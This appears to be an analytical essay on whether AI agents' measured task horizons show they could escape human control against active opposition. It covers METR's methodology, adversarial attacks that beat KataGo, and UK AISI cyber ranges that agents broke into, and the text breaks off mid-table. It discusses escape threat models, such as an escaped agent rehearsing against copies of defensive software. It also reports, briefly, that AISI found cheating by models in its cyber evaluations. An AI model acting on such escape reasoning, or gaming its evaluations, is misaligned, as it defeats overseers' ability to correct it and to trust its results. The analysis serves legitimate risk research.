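# AI agents against active human opposition, and what this shows about loss of control

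## Task horizons, loss of control and what an opponent changes

In the study of AI risk, loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its overseers' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. If a program misbehaves but a technician notices and shuts it down, that is not loss of control. Most of the concern is about agents, which are AI models that use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human direction. A typical agent has a command line, a budget of computing time and an instruction such as "find and fix the fault in this software".

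The usual measure of how much work an AI agent can do alone is its task horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled human would need for the task. The measure comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists better predictors of "capabilities which could lead to loss of control" among the organisation's aims. In almost all of METR's tasks, nobody tries to stop the agent, whereas an AI that escaped its overseers would face people who investigate, change their defences and strike back. It is an open question how far results obtained without opponents apply when there are some, but there is now some evidence from agents that have faced opponents in games, simulated networks, hacking contests and real intrusions.

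### How METR obtains a task horizon

The procedure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take a person anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. One of the easiest is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A mid-length task, at 56 minutes, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. Among the hardest are seven machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. In one of these, which co-author David Rein described on the AXRP podcast (*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*), part of a neural network has been scrambled, and the agent has to work out how and repair it.

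METR then timed software, machine-learning and security professionals, who had about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts (multiply the n completion times together and take the nth root), which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. For 21 tasks, METR had to estimate the length instead.

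The agent then attempts each task about eight times, and code scores each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at roughly human performance.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve running between 0 and 1, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The formula is

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

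Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit estimates h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A ratio of five, the middle of that range, gives a β of about 0.86 (with natural logarithms). On that curve o3 would succeed 98% of the time on a one-minute task, 80% on a 22-minute task, 50% on a 110-minute task and 22% on an eight-hour one. Its success rate would therefore fall gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at 110 minutes.

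A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run unattended. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

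Task horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to the material. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some of METR's own software faults to fix, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A horizon therefore compares an agent with a competent newcomer, which matters when the agent faces opposition because the defenders of a network usually know it well.

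### Where measured horizons stand

Horizons have grown quickly. Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of GPT-2, released in 2019, at two seconds, and found that horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025 (95% interval 166 to 240 days). In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned in the same update that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it was then using.

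The reason is that, to find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks near that length, including some that the agent fails. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons take contractors eight hours or less, as METR acknowledged in late 2025, and leading models could already do many of them. The lengths assigned to the longest tasks are also the least reliable, because fewer than half of the human attempts at them tended to succeed. Once an agent passes nearly every task, its 50% point falls at lengths where there are hardly any data, and the estimate starts to depend on how the analyst fits the curve. Enlarging the suite in January 2026 helped somewhat. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on it and got values that mostly fell within the earlier margins of error. But in March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a single modelling mistake had lowered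 recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

Doublings of the time horizon are also not equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

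On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the title is a fair summary. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither exercise involved an opponent, so the update covers a wider range of work but comes little closer to testing models against active opposition.

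Even when nobody is trying to make agents fail, work outside the test suite seems to be harder than the suite suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March. An agent with a 16-hour horizon and the slope used above would complete roughly 77% to 86% of tasks that long. The comparison is rough, since the models and tasks differ and the figures are a company's estimates about itself. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more strongly from data of this kind that charts of benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in real research, and increasingly so. OpenAI's success rates doubled in seven months, which fits poorly with any suggestion of a standstill, but Naam's point seems right as a warning against reading "16 hours" literally.

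### From a long horizon to escaping control

The worry that agents could defeat people is no longer limited to distant forecasts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, of METR's technical staff, as expecting that if AI systems enter a feedback loop of speeding up their own development, the resulting systems could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". There is a case for caution about treating the horizon charts as evidence of that outcome, as some readers may.

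1. Task horizons come from static, mostly cooperative tasks.
2. Escaping human control would mean prevailing over people who resist.
3. Success where nobody resists does not by itself show success where people do.
4. So a long task horizon alone does not establish that an agent could escape human control.

Premise 1 is empirical, and METR's own documentation settles most of it. Kwa and colleagues say that their tasks typically use static environments, meaning ones that change only in response to the agent's own actions. They also say that very few of the tasks punish a single mistake and that none involves interacting with other autonomous agents. The tasks can fairly be called "cooperative" too, because METR checked that a person could complete every one from the instructions given, so there is always a solution to find. A small exception is five tasks that ask for code that is robust to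 an adversary, though by that description the opponent faces the agent's program rather than the agent itself.

Premise 2 is partly true by definition, since control is lost only when overseers cannot stop or correct the system. Whether they would notice and try is an empirical question. Control could also be lost without open resistance, for instance if nobody saw what was happening, and in that case the premise does not hold.

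Most of the disagreement is over premise 3. As worded, it is close to a truism, since evidence about one condition is not proof about another, but it leaves open how strong the evidence is. Two people can accept all four lines and still disagree about whether a 16-hour horizon is alarming, because one thinks general ability carries over almost fully into contests and the other thinks a competent defender cancels most of an agent's advantage. The argument doesn't settle which of them is right, and only cases with real opponents can. It is also compatible with the view of Kwa and colleagues that a system able to do month-long tasks, even at 50% reliability, might have the ability to cause catastrophic harm.

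Cotra's forecast concerns systems far more capable than today's and rests on an acceleration of AI research as well as on present abilities, so it is not a simple case of the inference that the argument rules out. Still, the forecast has a part about AI research and a part about conflict. METR chose software, security and AI research as its fields partly because its accounts of catastrophic risk depend on those skills, as Rein explains in the AXRP interview. The task horizon gives fairly direct evidence about whether AI could speed up AI research, but very little about what happens in a conflict.

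### What an opponent changes

An adaptive opponent is a person or program that observes the agent and changes its own behaviour to defeat the agent. Adding one to a static environment not only makes tasks harder but also breaks several assumptions behind the measurement of task horizons.

An opponent can change the task while the agent is doing it. Kwa and colleagues rated how "messy" tasks are, and agents do worse on messier ones. One of the features they used is a dynamic environment, which changes in ways that matter to success even if the agent does nothing. Weather can change a task in this way, but an opponent's changes are worse because they are aimed at the agent's plan. The formula above treats t as a fixed property of the task. Under opposition t also depends on the opponent, just as the time a skilled person takes to win a game of chess depends on the other player. Suppose that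 an agent with a 16-hour horizon starts a job that would take a person four hours unopposed, and that defenders keep undoing its progress until the job amounts to 16 hours of work. On the same curve as before, its chance of success drops from about 77% to 50%. This is a mild case, because more work would still get the job done. Defenders can also disconnect the machine, which prevents the agent from finishing however much work it does.

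Mistakes also do more damage when an opponent can exploit them. METR's rating scheme has an entry for this, covering tasks in which other agents or programs "actively exploit weakness or suboptimal behavior". In most of the suite, an agent that makes an error loses only the time it takes to correct it, and Kwa and colleagues credit part of the growth in horizons to better recovery. In a sample of failed runs, an older GPT-4 model repeated a failed action in 12 of 31 cases, and the later o1 in 2 of 32. Trying different approaches until one succeeds works well when failures have no lasting consequences. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.6%. If the first failure alerts a defender who then closes the way in, the chance stays at 50%. Long operations also suffer when there are no second chances. If each of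 ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed only 60% of the time. METR's method is least informative at about this level of reliability, because the suite has too few tasks to measure horizons at 95% with confidence.

An opponent can also target an agent's weaknesses. GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and a fixed suite mixes those with tasks it always passed. A defender who discovers what defeats an agent has no reason to present it with anything else. Even an accurate average over tasks can then be a poor guide to the result.

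Finally, noise and delay matter more against human opponents than in a static test. Noise here means the traces that an agent leaves as it works, such as failed log-ins, odd traffic and altered files. In a static test, these don't affect the score. None of the 16 features in METR's rating scheme concerns being noticed, and a run that makes mistakes for hours before reaching the pass mark scores the same as a clean, quick one, provided that it stays within its limits. Against people, each trace is a chance of discovery, and each hour gives them longer to find it. This may not always favour the defender, because agents work fast, and an agent that finishes before anybody reads the alarm has avoided most of the risk.

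### Levels of opposition

"Opposition" can range from a password to an army, and a result against one kind may be weak evidence about another. The table roughly ranks the kinds of opposition from least to most able to respond.

| Level of opposition | What resists the agent | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; the setting changes only when the agent acts | A jigsaw puzzle on a kitchen table |
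| Fixed defences | Barriers that stay the same whatever the agent does | A padlock on a garden shed |
| Automated defences | Devices or programs that react by rules somebody set beforehand | A cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong PINs |
| Adaptive AI | An AI system that observes the agent and changes its behaviour to defeat it | A chess program that answers each move |
| Adaptive humans | People who observe the agent and change their behaviour to defeat it | A tennis player who spots a weak backhand and keeps hitting to it |
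| Organised human response | Many people who divide the work, share what they learn and bring in outside help | A police search for an escaped prisoner |

Almost all of METR's suite is in the top row of the table. The scale orders opponents by how freely they can respond, not by how strong they are. A bank vault will stop a burglar who could talk his way past the night watchman, and a strong chess program beats nearly every human player. An agent that succeeds at one level may therefore fail at a level above it in the table.

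Each case is placed by the opposition that acted, regardless of what else was available. If a company's large security team never notices an intruder, the intruder has beaten the company's fixed and automated defences but has not yet faced human opposition.

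## Game-playing systems against adaptive human players

Games provide the longest record of AI systems facing adaptive humans. Several programs have beaten elite players at games that once seemed too hard for computers. Yet a Go program far stronger than any human has lost nearly every game to an opponent that plays Go badly but has learned to trigger one flaw. Both results are possible because playing strength, like a task horizon, is an average, and an opponent who is trying to win looks for the situations where the program plays worst.

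### Exploitability

Exploitability measures that worst case. It is how much a best-responding opponent, meaning one who plays the most profitable reply available, can gain against a fixed strategy. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, define it as the average payoff of the best response minus the game's minimax value, which is the average payoff that a player can guarantee against perfect opposition. For a strategy s,

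exploitability(s) = [max over r of u(r, s)] − v.

Here u(r, s) is the average payoff that an opponent using strategy r earns against s, and v is the minimax value. In a fair game such as rock-paper-scissors, v is zero.

Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. Against an opponent who picks at random, this player breaks even, because every choice wins, loses and draws equally often. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, a gain of 0.1 points a round. Always playing rock gains nothing, and always playing scissors loses 0.1. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.1, which would not show up in any number of rounds against random opponents.

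Always playing paper is a bad strategy in general, since anyone who answers with scissors wins every round. It works only against players who favour rock, and detecting that preference takes many rounds. The paper player's score per round has a standard deviation of about 0.83 points, so an average gain of 0.1 points per round would take roughly 275 rounds to stand two standard errors above zero, which would clearly distinguish it from luck.

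### The attacks on KataGo

Go is a two-player board game in which each side places stones to surround territory, and captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches ahead. Search is measured in "visits", each roughly one position examined before choosing a move. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

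Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, only to beat KataGo. It started from random play and trained against frozen copies of KataGo, which did not learn from the games. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. Because an untrained attacker would have lost every game to the full program, they began with early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones, with more search, as the attacker's win rate rose.

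Training the first attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

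So they repeated the training against the patched program. This took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and produced a quite different attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo evaluates these rings so badly that its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

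The attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. It also won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched version at ten million visits a move, which takes over an hour a move on a high-end home computer.

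The attacker is a poor player by ordinary standards, and its strategy works only against opponents with a particular weakness. A novice on the research team beat it twice, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

People can also carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, studied the attacker's games and then played unaided. *Human games*, the project's archive of these matches, lists 14 wins in 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest program on the KGS Go server. Pelrine also won after giving that program nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a top human would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero, a separate Go program, at 4,096 visits, so the flaw is not limited to one program.

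### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved program. The retrained attacker won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, using a slightly altered version of the same attack.

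Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo, which had at least three times as much of this training, and two defences of their own. For the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new Go program on a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from the way KataGo's network processes the board in small local patches. They then trained new attackers against each program.

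| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring attack by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
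| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring attack by the ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision-transformer program | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The only new idea was the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. Every other attack in the table is a variant of the ring, as KataGo's lead developer said of two of them in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research. To a human player, the variants differ little and are about equally easy to defend against. A novice can learn the defence from a short explanation, whereas KataGo had to learn each variant more or less separately.

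None of the defences stopped the attacks, but they made them harder. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the defended program's training compute, but it stalled at higher levels of search, and the ninth-round attacker needed 26%. The attacks also became harder for a human to copy. Pelrine beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on the third attempt with one form of the ring attack, but needed more than 20 attempts at 512 visits with another. He could make the gift attack work only when KataGo was barely searching.

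Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes few resources, and their results suggest that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might one day protect against new ones too. The versions they tested are now more than two years old. Their finding is best read as describing a contest between attackers and defenders in which the side that adapted last usually won.

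### Programs that beat strong human players

Other systems have done well against elite humans. How much these results offset KataGo's depends on what the humans could find out about their opponents.

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, by Brown and Sandholm, presented Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. According to Carnegie Mellon University, its main test pitted one copy against five professionals at a time for 10,000 hands over 12 days. The professionals came from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Pluribus won 48 milli big blinds a hand, a very high rate, according to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em*. A milli big blind is a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two compulsory bets. At the stakes implied by the figures in Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much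 conquered poker*, that is about $480 for every 100 hands. In a second format, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won by 32 milli big blinds a hand.

The professionals had some chance to adapt, and Discover quotes the researchers as saying that Pluribus wins even when humans have time to observe it. With 13 players sharing five seats, each saw about 3,800 hands on average. That is many more rounds than the rock-paper-scissors example needs, but luck plays a much larger part in poker, and the players had no copy to practise against. Pluribus also belongs to a family of programs that look for weaknesses in their own play using counterfactual regret minimisation, which repeatedly shifts a strategy towards the actions that would have had better results. This method brings exploitability down towards zero in two-player games, but there is no such guarantee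 with six players, so the evidence for Pluribus is mainly its playing record.

In matches that DeepMind broadcast in January 2019, AlphaStar, its program for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. Each game in a series was against a different version of the program, so neither player could use what he had learned from the previous one. MaNa then won a live rematch against another version. He repeatedly threatened its base with a small airborne force, and its main army turned back each time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) reports that a later AlphaStar reached the game's top league, above 99.8% of ranked players. It played a few dozen games with each of the game's three races, under anonymous accounts. Its training had included "exploiter"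 programs, which were trained to find weaknesses in the main one. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a league may be more robust than plain self-play, though it requires more computation.

Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players negotiate in private, form alliances and then reveal their moves simultaneously. In 2022, Meta's researchers entered it in an online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people. Its average score was more than double that of its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Opponents could adapt to its behavior within a game, but not to its being a machine, because it played anonymously. A player who knew might have looked up its past games or tested how it responded to odd promises.

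These three results show that AI systems can beat strong players who respond to them move by move, but they are only weak evidence that the systems had no serious flaw. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they did. If years of open access did not reveal the ring attack, 12 days of poker or a few dozen anonymous games would probably not reveal a similar weakness.

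For loss of control, though, the short matches may be the more relevant comparison, because people trying to stop an escaped agent would not have years to find its weaknesses.

### Language models in strategic games

Each of the systems above was built for one game, whereas today's agents run on general language models. These models have a much weaker record in strategic games, but most of the tests use programs or other models as opponents, so the results provide little direct evidence about play against humans.

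In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tested models in May 2026 against GTOWizard, a leading "game-theory-optimal" program, which aims for equilibrium play. They gave each model a library of rules written by human poker experts, which narrowed its choice to reasonable actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lost 57 milli big blinds a hand (±21), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 lost 80 (±29) and 87 (±64). The rules had cut the models' losses by 49% to 61% compared with an ordinary prompt. Even the smallest of these losses is larger than Pluribus's margin over professionals, although the comparison is rough because the opponents differ.

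The losses also give only a lower estimate of the losing players' exploitability, which is the most that any opponent could win from them. An equilibrium player doesn't look for an opponent's habits, so a program that did could presumably win more. The agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026), for example, learned to exploit several types of flawed player in two miniature versions of poker, while staying competitive against equilibrium play.

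*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports a test in which each model played France in 20 games of Diplomacy, with three rounds of negotiation before each set of moves. Larger models scored higher on average. The game software rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, a basic error that an opponent would not have to provoke. Without negotiation, OpenAI's o3 outscored Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). With negotiation, the gap shrank to 0.65 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.79). One possible explanation is that o3 kept agreements that weakened its position. If so, its skill at planning moves carried over poorly to games where other players could influence it by talking to it, though 20 games are too few to be confident.

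Progress has been quick, though from a low base. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), none of nine models won or drew a game against perfect-play programs in Connect Four or strong engines in chess. The best of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, drew 90% of its games of noughts and crosses, which a careful player can always draw. Most of the models tested could not complete a simplified game of Diplomacy with effectively no opponents. Those models are long out of date, and the poker results are a better guide to recent ones, which play competently but still lose steadily to a specialist program.

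### How much carries over to loss of control

Results from games could make an escaped agent seem more or less capable against people than it would be, because they depend on features of games that a real conflict would lack. Pluribus therefore doesn't show that AI systems already outwit people who resist them, and the ring attack doesn't show that people will always find a weakness.

Fixed rules and fast self-play favour the AI system. KataGo could play millions of games against itself because a computer can simulate Go perfectly with little compute. No comparable simulator exists for a cloud provider's security team, a police investigation or a company deciding whether to switch off its servers. An agent could practise some of the skills it would need, such as breaking into a test network, but it could not learn from millions of realistic attempts to evade people. Rules also limit what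 the humans may do. MaNa had to beat AlphaStar within StarCraft II and could not switch it off.

Win rates in games between equal sides are weak evidence about a contest between very unequal ones, and they could overstate or understate an agent's chances against humans. In poker, every player starts with the same chips, and in Go each side places one stone at a time. Humans opposing an escaped agent would start with control of most of the hardware, money and legal authority, but the agent might run many copies of itself in parallel, which no tournament would allow.

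The KataGo results overstate how well attackers would do against a real opponent. Wang and colleagues' method needed a frozen opponent and thousands of GPU-days of replays, and losing a game had no consequences. A 56% win rate is a success in a research paper, but at that rate people with only one attempt to stop an AI agent would have a 44% chance of failing. A real opponent might also change after each encounter. Tseng and colleagues suggest this as a defence for Go programs, which would keep updating while attackers try to learn their weaknesses. An agent that keeps notes on what went wrong would have a simple version of this defence.

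Replaying a frozen opponent is also possible outside games. A company whose model escaped would normally still have a copy of it, and could run that copy thousands of times in simulated situations to see what makes it fail. Human defenders rarely have this advantage against human intruders. Its value would depend on how realistic the simulations were and on whether the escaped agent still behaved like the copy. The agent could rehearse too. Much security software is public or on sale, so an agent could practise against a copy of the software before approaching a network that uses it, as KataGo's attacker practised against a copy of KataGo before each of its wins. Contests in which AI agents hack one another are a closer test of this than any board game.

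The possible lesson about weaknesses seems to me better supported than the one about strength, because one example is enough to establish it.

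## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, from undefended to hardened

An agent trying to stay beyond its overseers' reach would probably have to break into other people's computer networks. Cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising or testing attack and defence, offer a repeatable test of that ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release, has run a series of increasingly difficult ranges. In the spring of 2026 its agents faced weak fixed defences. By December they were getting past much stronger ones, some of them automated, though nobody tried to stop the agents in either case.

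### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI had earlier relied on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by retrieving a hidden string. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could solve any expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of them in April 2026. Each puzzle tests a skill in isolation, but a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI built its ranges to test the whole sequence.

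"The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from a first survey of the network to a complete takeover. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery. In both, the agent starts with access to the network, and the range's designers placed a chain of weaknesses for it to find. AISI tells the agent to attack and lets it use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The agent's score is the number of steps it completes, and it solves the range if it completes them all.

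AISI has published two estimates of how long The Last Ones would take a person. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gave 14 hours for a human expert, and the April evaluation gave 20 hours for "humans". The change in wording may or may not explain the gap. The choice of estimate makes little difference here. On the curve used earlier, an agent with a 16-hour task horizon would have a 53% chance of success on a 14-hour task and a 45% chance on a 20-hour one.

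The steps vary widely in length. The best run in the earlier paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those 22 would take a human only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours. The last ten steps therefore account for more than half of the time, and counting steps makes a partial run look closer to success than it was.

Models still improved quickly on the range. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in August 2024, averaged 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Each tenfold increase in the token budget added roughly the same number of steps, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. On an undefended network, using a larger budget requires only more money and time.

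The next results came from AISI's April evaluation and its May post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which is mainly about task horizons on shorter hacking problems.

| Model | The Last Ones, runs solved | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
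| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training, so the first and last Mythos rows show two stages of one model. The April checkpoint averaged 22 steps. Since three runs completed all 32, the seven that failed must have averaged about 18, which is not far ahead of Opus 4.6. Ten runs are also too few to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 60% one with any confidence. The newer checkpoint's results on Cooling Tower are better evidence of improvement, because the most recent models in the earlier paper averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps. However, the April checkpoint got stuck on the ordinary office-computing parts of that range, so its failure is little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

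GPT-5.5 was the second model to solve The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees cyber attack abilities as increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. If so, a developer could unintentionally produce an agent that is good at breaking into networks.

### What the early ranges left out

In the April post, AISI noted that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive software, and that a model faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It called the networks "undefended" in May and repeated the caveat in July, when it compared openly available models with the leading closed ones.

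Without defenders, The Last Ones is a static environment like METR's tasks. If the agent takes over a machine at step 5, it still has that machine at step 25, whereas a human defender could have changed the passwords or restored the machine from a backup by then. The agent also has the advantage that the range's designers put a way through it.

Because the models faced no penalty for triggering alerts, the results provide almost no evidence about whether they can avoid triggering them. A completion rate of six in ten could mean that the models are bad at avoiding alerts, or that they would be quite good at it if told to try, though they would work more slowly.

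AISI said in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and that its future work would use hardened networks with active monitoring and real-time incident response. The range it reported on eight months later was hardened but did not include real-time incident response.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route through it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026).

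Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes the design in more detail, drawing on AISI's technical report. The company's accounts and permissions are split into three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. Privileged administrators have to work from a dedicated machine. Traffic inside the network is signed or encrypted, and endpoint protection software on each computer detects and blocks suspicious activity. The agent starts on its own attack machine, with a connection to the network but no account on it. Its goal is to gain administrative control of the research part's Windows computers, which it proves by retrieving one particular administrator credential. AISI gave the agents no guidance beyond this goal.

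Two OpenAI models solved the range, and an older one did not.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which also reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Twelve successes in twelve runs rule out, at the usual 95% level, a true success rate below about 74% on this range. That is a much firmer result than any on The Last Ones, where no model had managed more than six in ten.

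Some press coverage makes GPT-6.2 Astra look faster than it usually was. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), for example, reports that the model took just over five hours. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* makes clear that this was its fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long.

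Without a planted route to follow, the models formed hypotheses about how the hardened services behaved, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges. It matters for the argument about task horizons, because one reason to discount results from static tasks is that somebody has always made sure a solution exists. Nobody had done so here, and the two models found a way through every time.

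Engadget reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, and quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that they had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". The forecasters knew the range and had tested the leading models for years, so their mistake is a reason to be wary of any estimate of how long fixed defences will last.

### How the test conditions affected the result

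The largest known flaw in the test was an accidental misconfiguration of the range's router, which let the models reach protected internal systems directly. AISI had intended them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. The models still had no log-in details, but they started from what AISI calls "assumed compromise", as if they had already got past the outer layer. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the fault cannot explain the whole result. It is unknown how the two Astra models would have done without it.

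Agents often benefit from defects in their tests. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The router fault made the range the models solved easier than the one AISI had designed. Using it was not necessarily cheating, though, since real routers also have faults and intruders exploit them.

The other conditions pull in both directions.

| Condition of the test | Likely effect on the models' success |
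|---|---|
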